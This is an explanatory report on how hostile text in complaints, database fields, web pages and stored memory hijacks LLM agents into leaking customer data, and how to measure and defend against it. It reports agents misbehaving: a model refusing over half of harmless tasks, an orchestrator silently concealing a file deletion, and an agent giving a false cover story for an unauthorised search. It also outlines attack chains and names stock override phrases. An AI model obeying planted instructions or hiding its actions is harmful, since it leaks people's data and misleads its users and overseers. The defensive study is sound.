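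It is hard to be sure that every route out is closed. Microsoft, Salesforce and Anthropic all had large security teams and outbound restrictions on their own products, and researchers found ways around all of those restrictions. A vendor that starts with a connected product and blocks each route after someone reports it will always have an incomplete list. A company that builds its own agent can start with no network access, no DNS and plain-text output, then add one checked route for each thing the agent has to send. It can still make mistakes, but it has far fewer routes to examine.

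Removing an agent's outbound channels limits some jobs more than others. The complaints digest is almost as useful in plain text, but a research assistant loses most of its value without web access. An agent that answers customers needs at least one outbound channel, and the attacker may be one of the permitted recipients, as in the Agent Builder workflow.

The retailer can restrict what such an agent's replies contain. For example, the agent could be allowed only to choose among 16 prepared replies, with ordinary software filling in the order details from the complainant's own record. Staff would have to answer complaints that fitted none of the 16. A hostile complaint might still make the agent's choice depend on another customer's data, but each choice carries only four bits, and a 100-byte record contains 800. The attacker would need 200 replies to extract one record, whereas a single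 free-form reply can carry 50 records.

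## Do several cooperating agents or a stored memory change the risk?

The retailer could also divide the complaints agent's job among three agents, with one reading complaints, one searching customer records and one sending replies. No single agent could then do all three. But the agents have to pass their results to each other, and those results can include a hostile instruction from a complaint. The instruction can also remain in a stored note until an agent with more access reads it.

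### The orchestrator and its specialists

In an orchestrator arrangement, a central agent breaks the user's request into smaller tasks and gives each one to a specialist, an agent with its own instructions and a few tools. The specialist answers in ordinary language, and the orchestrator reads the answer before deciding what to do next. Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) explain in *OMNI-LEAK* that this should contain damage because each specialist works alone and doesn't know the others exist, so an attacker who takes over one gains little.

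At the retailer, a hostile complaint could completely control the reading agent, but that agent has no database tool. However, its summary goes to the orchestrator, which can call the agent that searches the records. If the summary contains the attacker's request to look up other customers, the orchestrator may treat it as part of the job and pass it to the database agent, which is supposed to carry out the orchestrator's requests.

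AppOmni, which sells monitoring for AI agents, tested an attack on ServiceNow, whose software many companies use for support tickets. It set up one agent that summarised tickets and another that could read and change records. The attacker had a basic account that could create tickets but not read other people's. An instruction in the attacker's ticket asked for the contents of a restricted ticket and suggested finding another agent if the first one couldn't help. When an administrator had the ticket processed, ServiceNow's software brought in the more powerful agent, which copied the restricted text into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read it.

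Both agents were working with the administrator's rights, and ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was switched on. By default, agents that a company deploys in the same place can find and call each other. ServiceNow told AppOmni that this was intended. The Hacker News reported in November 2025 that ServiceNow then described the risks more clearly in its documentation. AppOmni advises putting agents with different duties in separate teams and having a person approve any change to a record.

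### OMNI-LEAK

Naik and colleagues measured how often such a chain works. Their orchestrator had two specialist agents, a SQL agent that turned questions into database queries and a notification agent that sent emails. The database had a public table of employees and their departments, and a private table of their Social Security numbers. The SQL agent had only the access rights of the person asking, so for an ordinary user it could not open the private table or find out that the table existed.

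This is a stricter arrangement than the one in the Supabase demonstration, where the assistant's account was exempt from the rules. The attacker had to wait for a user with more rights:

1. The attacker put instructions in a department name in the public table.
2. A privileged user asked a harmless question, such as which department an employee worked in.
3. The SQL agent read the department name, followed the instructions and fetched the Social Security numbers, which this user was allowed to see.
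4. Its answer to the orchestrator included the numbers and a request to email them to an outside address.
5. The orchestrator passed the request to the notification agent, which sent the email.

Naik and colleagues did not specify how the text would get into the database, but one route they suggest is a customer complaint that a company's software stores automatically.

The study tested five models with ten attacks, each in two versions. In one version the attacker knew the name of the private table, and in the other they knew nothing about the database. Each model went through 3,000 runs, and a run counted as a leak only if the correct data reached the attacker's address. The table gives the average number of user questions per leak for the middle of three database sizes. Each figure is based on 500 runs.

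| Model | Attacker knew the table name | Attacker did not |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 4 | 7 |
| gpt-4.1 | 17 | 34 |
| gemini-2.5-flash | 17 | 20 |
| o4-mini | No leaks | No leaks |
| claude-sonnet-4 | No leaks | No leaks |

One leak per seven questions is a success rate of about 15%, and one per 34 is about 3%. Across all its runs, o4-mini leaked once and claude-sonnet-4 never did. Even a low rate can matter, because the planted text stays in the table, as the lead did in SalesBleed. If one question in 500 caused a leak, a company where 100 employees each ask one question a day could expect a leak within about five days.

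Claude-sonnet-4 often recognised the planted text as suspicious, but its resistance depended on how the attack tried to get the data out. In another version of the test, Naik and colleagues removed the notification agent and used an almost identically worded attack to copy the private data into the public table. When the attacker knew the table name, claude-sonnet-4 now leaked about once every 9 to 12 questions. The researchers suspect that the model had learned in training to spot phishing that involves email addresses, though they did not test this.

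With claude-sonnet-4 as the orchestrator and gpt-4.1-mini as the specialists, the data leaked once every 6 to 16 questions. The weaker model had paraphrased the attacker's instruction, and the stronger one saw only the harmless-looking paraphrase. When the models swapped roles, leaks were rare or absent. The agent that reads complaints is therefore the one that most needs to resist an attack. Using the retailer's cheapest model there to save money would be risky, even though summarising is easy.

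Adding agents did not reliably make the system safer. When the attacker didn't know the table name, gpt-4.1 copied private data into the public table once every 167 to 250 questions if the user spoke to the SQL agent directly, and once every 42 to 63 questions with an orchestrator in between. The differences were smaller or inconsistent for other models.

The largest database had only 100 rows per table, and all five models date from 2025 or earlier. The researchers wrote the attacks by hand, and a more determined attacker could probably improve them.

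### Protecting each agent separately

Newer models resist standard attacks better. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 attack cases per model on teams of agents that handled email, banking, travel and workplace chat. Data theft was only one of the attacks' goals. The attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5 might still fail against attacks designed for it. Fable 5 also refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, so attacks on it may have failed partly because it was reluctant to do the work at all.

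The researchers then protected every agent with CaMeL, a design in which the model that plans an agent's actions never receives untrusted text. This stopped the OMNI-LEAK attack in all five trials, but another attack succeeded. A user asked the orchestrator to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack, and the applicant database contained an instruction to email the same data to an outsider. The SQL agent and the orchestrator both followed their plans, but the orchestrator pasted the summary, with the planted instruction, into its request to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and added the email to its plan.

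Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because text that one agent handles as untrusted becomes a trusted instruction for the next. Protecting each agent separately reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, and every attack that still worked used boundary laundering. No attacks worked after the researchers split the messages between agents into an instruction, which may not contain anything that came from a tool, and data, which the receiving agent's planning model never reads.

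A second agent that checks the first one's work can follow the same planted instruction. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes a run in which a user wanted programming advice from a web page that contained a planted instruction to delete a file. The first agent deleted the file and returned the advice. The checking agent opened the page, confirmed that the advice was accurate and carried out the same deletion. The orchestrator gave the user the advice and did not mention the missing file. Both agents used the same model, so a different one might have noticed the instruction, but the checker would have been safer without access to tools while it read the page.

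### Trojan Hippo

Without a memory, an agent starts each session with an empty context, so a hostile message stops affecting it when the session ends. Many assistants now have a memory, a store of notes or past conversations that the software adds to the context of later sessions. A malicious instruction saved there can cause a theft long after the agent read the attacker's message.

In *Trojan Hippo*, Piet, Das and colleagues (2026) tested an attack through stored memory on a simulated assistant that could read a user's inbox and send email. The attacker sends the user one email containing instructions, which end up in the assistant's memory when the user asks it to read the inbox. The instructions have no effect until the user mentions a sensitive subject, such as tax, health or a legal problem. The assistant then emails the user's message to the attacker.

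The researchers tried four kinds of memory and let 100 harmless sessions pass between the attacker's email and the sensitive question. The attacks then succeeded at these rates:

| Memory | How it works | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written list | The agent saves notes, and every session starts with all of them | 85% | 15% |
| Extracted facts | A second model picks out facts, and software retrieves the relevant ones | 80% | 85% |
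| Searchable archive | Software retrieves passages from past conversations | 85% | 80% |
| Running history | As much recent conversation as fits stays in the context | 100% | 60% |

These rates come from tests with a well-prepared attacker who knew the assistant's instructions and its type of memory. A program generated many versions of each email, tried them on a practice copy of the assistant and kept the best. The researchers tested those on new cases. Results varied with the order of the harmless sessions. In 20 repetitions with Gemini and the running history, the attack always worked in 14 and was much less reliable in the other six. Emails tuned for GPT-5-mini also worked unchanged on the larger GPT-5 in 70% of cases with the archive and 35% with the running history, but almost never with the other two memory types.

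Malicious instructions saved in an agent's memory have an advantage over ones it has just read, because the software usually puts memories in the system prompt, where the developer's own rules normally go. Defences that mark tool results as untrusted therefore miss them, and training a model to give the system prompt more authority can help the attacker.

For the theft to succeed, the assistant has to store the instructions, retrieve them later and send the data. Piet and colleagues tested four defences that each interrupt one of these steps. With Gemini and the searchable archive, the results were:

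| Defence | Attack success | Harmless tasks completed | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 99% | Nothing |
| Store only the user's own messages | 5% | 89% | Recall of the assistant's earlier suggestions |
| Store nothing from sessions that opened the inbox | 5% | 71% | Recall of anything from those sessions |
| Limit each memory to 80 characters | 30% | 89% | The meaning of some longer notes |
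| Block sending after contact with untrusted text | 0% | 71% | Reading email and answering it in one session |

The 80-character limit is the weakest defence because an attacker can write a shorter instruction. When used with the written list, the limit left Gemini's result unchanged at 85%.

Blocking the send tool is the only one of the four defences that has a proof. Ordinary code labels every memory the assistant writes after opening the inbox. If a later session retrieves a labelled memory, the code switches off sending for the rest of that session. The proof holds however the model behaves, as long as the labels follow the text wherever it goes. This suits an assistant that rarely needs to answer email, but a complaints agent could never send a reply on its own, because every complaint is untrusted.

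Researchers have planted memories in commercial services too. In a Unit 42 demonstration on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents, instructions from a web page ended up in the summary that the agent saved at the end of a session. In later sessions, those instructions made the agent send out the user's conversation history. Unit 42 attributed this to prompt injection in general rather than to a flaw in Amazon's service.

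Agents can also share a memory by accident. SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’* describes a later Unit 42 finding about AgentCore, another Amazon service. AgentCore's starter kit created permissions that let any agent read and alter the memory of every other agent in the same account. An attacker who took over an agent with no database access could therefore leave instructions in the memory of an agent that had it. Amazon replied that those permissions "should never be used in a production system".

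### A digest written on Monday and read on Friday

The retailer's digest becomes a memory as soon as another agent reads it, even if the system has no special memory feature. Suppose the agent that reads complaints on Monday can only open them and write the digest. On Friday, a second agent reads the week's digests, looks up customers in the CRM and sends follow-up messages.

A hostile complaint arrives on Monday, and the agent that summarizes it for the company's internal digest includes what looks like a follow-up task involving other customers' details. This agent leaks nothing because it has no access to customer records. On Friday, a second agent that does have access reads the digest and carries out the task. Deleting the complaint on Tuesday would not have prevented this, because the task was already in the digest. Friday's log would show only that an agent worked from an internal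 document.

Meta's Rule of Two could miss this, because it applies to a single session. Monday's session has untrusted input but no private data. Friday's has private data and outgoing messages, but appears to have no untrusted input. The retailer would have to treat the digest as untrusted, even though its own agent wrote it, because the content came from strangers.

Reading a whole week's digests at once also increases the possible loss. If software limits each lookup to the complainant's own record, one hostile complaint can reach up to 2,500 records instead of 500.

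It also lets an attacker split an instruction across several complaints. Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Divide and Inject*, found that agents could assemble an instruction from fragments in the texts they read. Such attacks succeeded 61.4% of the time on average across seven models, compared with 32.8% for similar attacks that stated the whole instruction in one place. A filter that checks complaints one by one might not flag any of them.

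### Free text and restricted values

Dividing the work between agents protects the database if the agent that reads strangers' text can send only restricted values to the agent with database access. A restricted value is one that ordinary code can check against a short list or a fixed format, such as a category or a number. Free text is unsafe because it can carry a stranger's instruction to the agent with access.

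Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested a similar approach in *AgentSys*. Their main agent gives each tool call to a worker with a separate context. The worker returns only the values the main agent asked for, in a format that ordinary code checks. On AgentDojo, a standard set of prompt injection tests, 2.19% of attacks succeeded with this isolation alone, and further checks reduced that to 0.78%. The protected agents completed about as many harmless tasks as unprotected agents did.

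Isolation helps partly because the main agent doesn't keep rereading the hostile text. In an ordinary agent, a hostile instruction stays in the context and can influence every later step. When Wen and colleagues tested unprotected agents on four-step tasks, these instructions succeeded 60.5% of the time when they arrived in the first step and 5.9% when they arrived in the third.

The retailer could replace Monday's written digest with a form. For each complaint, the agent would choose one of 12 categories, one of three levels of urgency, and whether the customer wants a refund, yes or no. Ordinary software would add the complaint number. This leaves the agent only 72 possible entries, none of which can hold an instruction. An attacker could still get a complaint about a late parcel filed as an urgent refund claim.

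Friday's agent would also have to work without opening the original complaints. The customer records also contain text written by strangers, but software could insert names and addresses into the replies without showing them to the model.

Staff would have to read any complaint that didn't fit the form. They would probably soon ask for a notes field so that the agent could pass on details the categories leave out. If Friday's agent could read that field, an attacker could use it to send instructions again.

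## How often do these attacks succeed?

An instruction in that notes field does nothing unless the model follows it. Researchers attack simulated agents to measure how often this happens, and their published rates range from zero to more than 90%. The rates vary because both the models and the tests differ, so readers need to know what the testers counted as an attack and as a success to interpret a rate.

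### What a test counts as a leak

To test the complaints agent, researchers would give it an ordinary task, such as answering a complaint about a late parcel. They would plant an instruction in the complaint and a secret, such as another customer's phone number, in the database. The attack succeeds if the secret reaches a mailbox the researchers control. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed.

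A separate score records whether the agent answered the complaint properly. Without it, an agent that refused all work would look perfectly secure. Claude Fable 5 refused some of the work in the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues.

Much of this method comes from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which uses four simulated environments (an office, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank) filled with invented data. Each environment has a list of user tasks and a list of attacker goals, and *AgentDojo* pairs every task with every goal. The bank's 16 tasks and nine goals make 144 test cases, and the four environments together make 629. The collection has since grown to more than 900, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

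AgentDojo reports three scores:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it.
- Utility under attack is the share of test cases in which it completes the user's task and does nothing harmful.
- Targeted attack success rate is the share of test cases in which it carries out the attacker's goal.

Ordinary code determines each result by checking the environment afterwards, for example whether the outbox contains an email to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a second language model as the judge, because an instruction that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too.

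An attack can fail even if the model doesn't resist it. In 2024 the more capable models were easier to attack, probably because weaker ones often bungled the attacker's task. To check whether a model can do the task at all, AgentDojo can also present it as an ordinary request.

Results varied widely within the same model. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded 92% of the time in the Slack environment, where the attacker wrote much of the text that the tools returned. One goal at the travel agency required the agent to book an expensive hotel and email out the user's personal information. It never succeeded because the model often did only one of the two. The complaints agent is closer to the Slack case because the attacker writes the whole complaint.

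### A banking agent and its customer's details

Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, used AgentDojo's fictitious bank to test whether an agent would pass on personal data it had seen while doing its job. They planted an instruction, presented as an important message from the user, that told the agent to email some of the user's details to an outside address before continuing with the task.

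In a test of these attacks on six models and 16 banking tasks, most models leaked some data in about 20% of cases. Llama 4, an open model from Meta, did so in about 40%.

Success depended heavily on what the attacker asked for. Requests for details such as the account balance and address, but not the password, succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet 93% of the time. Requests for the password alone failed every time against every model except Llama 4. The researchers attribute this to safety training, which seems to have made the models less likely to reveal passwords in particular.

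Attacks that asked for the password together with another detail succeeded more often than those that asked for the password alone, but mainly because the researchers counted a leak of any detail as a success. When they counted only passwords, GPT-3.5 Turbo leaked one in three of the 16 tasks, Llama 4 in two, and the other models in none. More of the models leaked passwords when the request included two other details instead of one.

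This is a concern for the retailer because its customer records are much more like the details the models leaked than the ones they did not leak.

Alizadeh and colleagues then wrote 32 more tasks, making 48 in total, and ran them on GPT-4o alone. On average, about 15% of attacks succeeded. They succeeded most often when the task was to look up account information, manage profiles and logins, or deal with security alerts, and less often when it involved payments or analysis of past transactions. The researchers' explanation is that an attack succeeds more easily when it resembles the task, so an agent that is already fetching personal data is easily led to send it somewhere. The complaints agent fits that description because it looks up a customer and then writes to someone.

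These results are from June 2025, and all six models now have successors. The attack was a single, undisguised request. Current leading models would probably refuse it far more often, but a competent attacker today would not use it.

### 272,000 attempts in a public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on attacks that people wrote for a public competition with $40,000 in prizes. Gray Swan, which tests AI systems for security weaknesses, ran the competition, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and the British government's AI security institute helped to design it. Some of the researchers work for companies whose models were included, though the organisers hid the models' names from participants.

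Each scenario consisted of a conversation in progress, a place for the attacker's text and a harmful action. An attempt succeeded if the agent took the action and, in most scenarios, its final answer to the user showed no sign of it. In total, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded.

The share of attacks that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But participants could keep trying, and at least one attack worked against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

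Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on this kind of vulnerability, because participants had advantages that a real attacker would lack. They could read the conversation before writing their text, and they knew exactly which action the agent had to take. Someone filling in the retailer's form would have to discover or guess this information.

The true rates are not necessarily lower, for two reasons. First, the rule that attacks must leave no sign excluded many that did the damage. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, roughly twice its official rate, but its answer revealed the attack in about half of those. An attacker who already has the customer records may not care whether the theft is noticed. Second, the participants were not the best possible attackers. OpenAI later ran an automated attacker, GPT-Red, on its own copy of the competition.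 Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human participants.

An attack written for one model often works on others, especially less resistant ones. Gray Swan's team reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model in the competition. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. None of those that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. One template, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

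### Models from the second half of 2026

Gray Swan turned attacks from its competitions into a benchmark, and developers now report results on it when they release a model. The usual figure is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over the scenarios. The figures for Claude models come from The Decoder, and those for GPT models come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

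| Model | At least one success in 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |

The two companies' figures are only roughly comparable, because OpenAI's cover 1,810 attacks from the competitions held in early 2026 and Anthropic may have used a different selection. Each company's newer models are clearly more resistant than its older ones. In September 2026 Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on this benchmark.

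These percentages can't be compared with the 0.5% for Opus 4.5 either, because that was a rate per attempt. The benchmark also replays old attacks that have all worked against some model before. This makes them stronger than a typical attempt, but nobody adapted them to the new model, as a real attacker would.

OpenAI also reports that indirect attacks by its automated attacker succeeded in 3.77% of attempts before GPT-6 Astra and 0.21% against it. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI trained Astra against the same kind of attacker, so the model may do less well against other attackers' methods.

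Attacks can succeed often against the smaller open models that some companies choose to save money. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested recent open models on AgentDojo settings chosen for their difficulty. Without added defences, 34.6% of attacks succeeded against Qwen3.5-27B and 47.2% against the smaller Qwen3-8B.

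The success rate depends on the setting as well as the model. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts when the model was writing code. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, without extra safeguards, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), which compares 13 models on AgentDojo, describes this problem in its title. The retailer therefore can't infer much about attacks through complaints from a developer's figure for web browsing or programming.

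### How a 1% success rate becomes a breach

Suppose each hostile complaint has a probability *p* of success, and the outcomes are independent, meaning that one result doesn't affect the next. An attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

*1 − (1 − p)^n*

For the retailer, this gives:

| Success rate per attempt | 10 hostile complaints | 100 | 500 | Attempts needed for an even chance |
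|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.3% | 69 |
| 0.21% | 2.1% | 19% | 65% | 330 |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39% | 690 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 6,900 |

The retailer would notice 500 hostile complaints in one day, because they would double its queue. But an attacker who sent ten a day would reach 500 in 50 days. Against an agent as resistant as GPT-6 Astra was in OpenAI's test (the 0.21% row), that attacker would have a 65% chance of at least one success. Against a model that resists 99.9% of attacks, the chance would still be 39%.

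The amount of data a successful attack yields depends on what the agent can access. With the retailer's original setup, a successful attack yields up to 50 records, but it yields no other customer's data if the agent can access only the complainant's own record when handling a complaint.

Real attempts are not independent, so the true chance of a breach can be lower or higher than the formula gives. For Opus 4.6, it was lower. If each attempt had succeeded independently 17.8% of the time, the chance of a breach would have been 95% after 15 attempts and nearly 100% after 200. The actual figure after 200 attempts was 78.6%, probably because some scenarios were much harder to attack than others, and repeating an attack doesn't help when the model reliably refuses it.

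An average success rate of 1% could mean that one wording in a hundred always works and the rest never do. An attacker who picks one wording at random and sends it 500 times then has a 1% chance of success, while one who tries 500 different wordings has a 99.3% chance. The formula gives 99.3% in both cases, so it overstates the risk from an attacker who repeats one wording.

It understates the risk from an attacker who learns. Each reply from the complaints agent gives the attacker some idea of what to change. In the competition, successes against several models came faster after a few thousand attempts, possibly because participants had found an approach that worked and reused it. An attacker can also practise privately on a copy of the agent, where failures have no consequences, and send the retailer only the best result.

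Companies that use the same model share its weaknesses, so an attack that fails at one will probably fail at the others. But if an attack succeeds at one company, a criminal who doesn't care whose data they steal can try it on all the others.

### Hostile instructions on the public web

All these rates apply only when someone attacks. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) looked at how often that happens. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl, along with two indexes of internet servers, and found 15,387 instructions aimed at AI systems. Most were meant to disrupt or deter programs that collect web content, often by telling the model to output random numbers. Others were meant to promote a product or expose bots.

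Only 13 were attempts to extract data, fewer than one in a thousand. Nine were aimed at a model's system prompt and four at other secrets. The main targets were customer-support agents, which Khodayari and colleagues note often have access to user data and internal systems.

The researchers also tested whether the instructions they had collected worked. In 5,200 trials, they asked 13 models to summarise web pages containing the instructions. Smaller models complied with the instructions up to 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text. When the page kept its original structure, between 0.2% and 1.1% of attempts worked.

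Google reached a similar conclusion in April 2026 after scanning the same public archive of web pages. It found a small number of unsophisticated instructions aimed at data theft, including one that looked like a website owner's experiment, and no significant use of the better methods that security researchers had published in 2025. Malicious instructions increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not give the underlying counts, so the increase may amount to few pages. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Forcepoint, a security company, published its own examples from live websites in the same week.

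Both scans would miss the attacks that should worry the retailer most. They began by searching for known phrases, such as an order to ignore previous instructions, so they would overlook a request disguised as a routine technical step, the kind that worked best in *The Framing Gap*. They also covered only public web pages, and a thief who wants one company's customer records has no reason to post instructions there. The thief could instead put them in a complaint form, an email or the description of a bank transfer, which a web crawler can't read.

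Neither Google nor Khodayari and colleagues traced any instruction on a web page to data that someone lost. The instructions are evidence of attempts, and laboratory tests in which models obey them suggest that the attempts could work. The Instagram takeovers had confirmed victims, but those were direct attacks.

Google expects more and better attacks soon. It says criminals have begun to automate their work with AI agents, which makes attacks cheaper. It also says the agents they might attack have become more capable and so more valuable as targets. The forecast is reasonable, but criminals' general use of AI is weak evidence that they are already stealing databases through other people's agents.

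### Testing an agent with fake customers

A company can test how vulnerable its own agent is without risking anyone's data. Reco, a security vendor, demonstrated this by planting a fake internal note in a lead record and having an Agentforce agent running on Claude Fable 5 work on that lead. The note contained an instruction to look up deals with an unrelated company. The agent did so despite instructions in its system prompt to treat the contents of records as data, and it explained the search to the user as a check for existing business. The test detected an unauthorised search, which is a step before a leak.

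The retailer could adapt AgentDojo's design, which lets anyone add their own tools, tasks and attacks:

1. Copy the agent with its real model, instructions, tools and permissions, but connect it to a database of invented customers. Give each one a phone number and an email address that appear nowhere else.
2. Submit ordinary complaints and hostile ones. The hostile ones should include disguised requests, and the testers should rewrite them after seeing the agent's replies, as an attacker would.
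3. Have ordinary code search everything that leaves the system for the invented details, including web requests and DNS lookups. It should also look for encoded versions of them.
4. Record separately whether the agent searched for another customer, whether it copied that customer's details into a reply, and whether they reached the testers' mailbox.
5. Score how well it handled the complaints, with and without an attack.

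Agents can also leak data when no attacker is involved. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, and recorded data exfiltration in 4.3% of cases. Telling the model when to ask for approval did not lower that rate.

A test with no leaks doesn't prove that the leak rate is zero. If the true rate were *p*, the probability of seeing no leaks in *n* independent attempts would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this probability to 5% gives a reasonably plausible upper limit of roughly 3/*n* for the true rate. After 300 attempts without a leak, the rate could still be as high as 1%, and the retailer would need about 3,000 such attempts to lower that limit to 0.1%. Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder. If each scenario counts as one independent attempt, the upper limit is about 2.3%.

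The estimate also applies only to attacks like those tested, so testing 3,000 copies of the same complaint would show very little about other attacks. The retailer would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model, the instructions or the tools.

The retailer could also add a few fake customers to the live database, using email addresses that belong to its security team and never placing orders for them. If one of those addresses appears in a reply to a complaint, or receives a message from a stranger, someone has obtained the record.

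## Can better-trained models, filters or human approval stop the leak?

A fake customer record alerts the retailer to a theft only after it has happened. To prevent one, the retailer could choose a model trained to resist hostile instructions, put a filter around it, or have an employee approve the agent's actions. All three make a successful attack less likely, but none changes which records the agent can reach.

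### Teaching a model to rank instructions

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), by OpenAI researchers, describes a way to train models to rank text by its source: the developer's system prompt first, then the user's messages, then tool results. The researchers generated training examples in which a lower source contradicted a higher one. When a tool result contained a planted instruction, the correct answer was the one the model would have given without that instruction. After many such examples, a model tends to ignore planted instructions it has never seen before.

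SecAlign, a 2025 method, trains a model on pairs of answers to the same poisoned text. One answer does what the user asked, and the other obeys the attacker. Training makes the first more likely and the second less likely.

The retailer can't train a leading model itself, but it can benefit from the model's training if its software delivers each complaint as a tool result. The software shouldn't paste complaints into the user's message, because the model is trained to give text there more authority than a complaint should have.

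The model follows the ranking only because it was trained to, so it can fail to do so. Rahman and Kim tried SecAlign on an agent with tools, and 32.5% of their disguised attacks still worked. Models also seem to resist planted instructions less reliably than direct challenges from a user. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% against direct attacks on the ranking in October 2026, but 97.13% against indirect ones. If the second figure means that 2.87% of attempts succeed, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 24 independent attempts.

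### What Anthropic measured in Claude Fable 5.1

A system card is the testing report that a developer publishes with a new model. The September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives unusually detailed figures for prompt injection. Anthropic has since released a successor, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

One test used a newer version of Gray Swan's benchmark of replayed competition attacks, with 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. The attackers' goals included stealing private data. The Claude models had no filter designed for prompt injection. Anthropic reports the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts:

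| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, failed 9.2% of the time within 15 attempts, and most of the others failed between 24% and 53% of the time. The failure rate also depended on the type of task. Within 15 attempts, Fable 5.1 failed 4.1% of the time when it operated a computer through its screen and 0.0% of the time when it called tools, as the complaints agent does.

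Opus 5 scored 2.0% on an earlier version of this benchmark and 4.8% on the new one. Most of the rise probably comes from the new version's nine extra scenarios and 670 extra attacks. A score on a fixed set of attacks therefore goes out of date as attackers find new ones, even if the model stays the same.

PromptArmor built a benchmark from long office tasks, such as analysing a portfolio of bonds and recommending trades. Its *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor knew of no other benchmark that had included a successful attack on that model. The company sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in finding them.

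### Filters on text, actions and internal activity

An input filter checks a complaint before the model acts on it, and an output filter checks what the agent is about to do. Both are usually classifiers trained on examples of attacks and harmless text. Anthropic combines an input classifier and an output classifier in a feature called auto mode, so an attack has to get past both.

In a browsing test, Anthropic replayed attacks that professional testers had written against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, making ten attempts in each of 110 environments. Against Fable 5.1, 2.64% of attempts succeeded without filters, and none succeeded with auto mode.

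Earlier filters were much less effective. In a test on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic gave an automated attacker 100 attempts in each browser environment. The attacker's success rate was 8.0% against the model alone, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. VentureBeat reports that when Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen, safeguards reduced the chance of a breach within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

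Output filters often look for sensitive data in outgoing text, but an attacker can have the model disguise the data first. Rahman and Kim built a filter that undid several common encodings before searching for the secret. It failed every time against an encoding they had left out.

Another approach marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it. Microsoft uses a version called spotlighting alongside a classifier, Prompt Shields, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. The software might, for example, insert an unusual character between all the words of a complaint, which leaves the text readable but marks the whole passage as coming from outside. In 2024 Microsoft researchers reported that spotlighting reduced the success rate of attacks from more than 50% to below 2%. But when Rahman and Kim tested a related defence, which keeps untrusted text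 in a separate channel, 38.8% of their disguised attacks succeeded, about as many as without any defence.

A newer kind of filter uses the model's internal activity. In August 2026 Dong and colleagues published tests of probes, simple classifiers that read the numbers inside a model just before it responds. A probe estimates whether the latest tool result contains a planted instruction. The tests covered eight open models and used attacks, tasks and system prompts that were not in the probes' training data. Given one example with a planted instruction and one without, the best probe for each model scored the one with the instruction as more suspicious at least 93% of the time.

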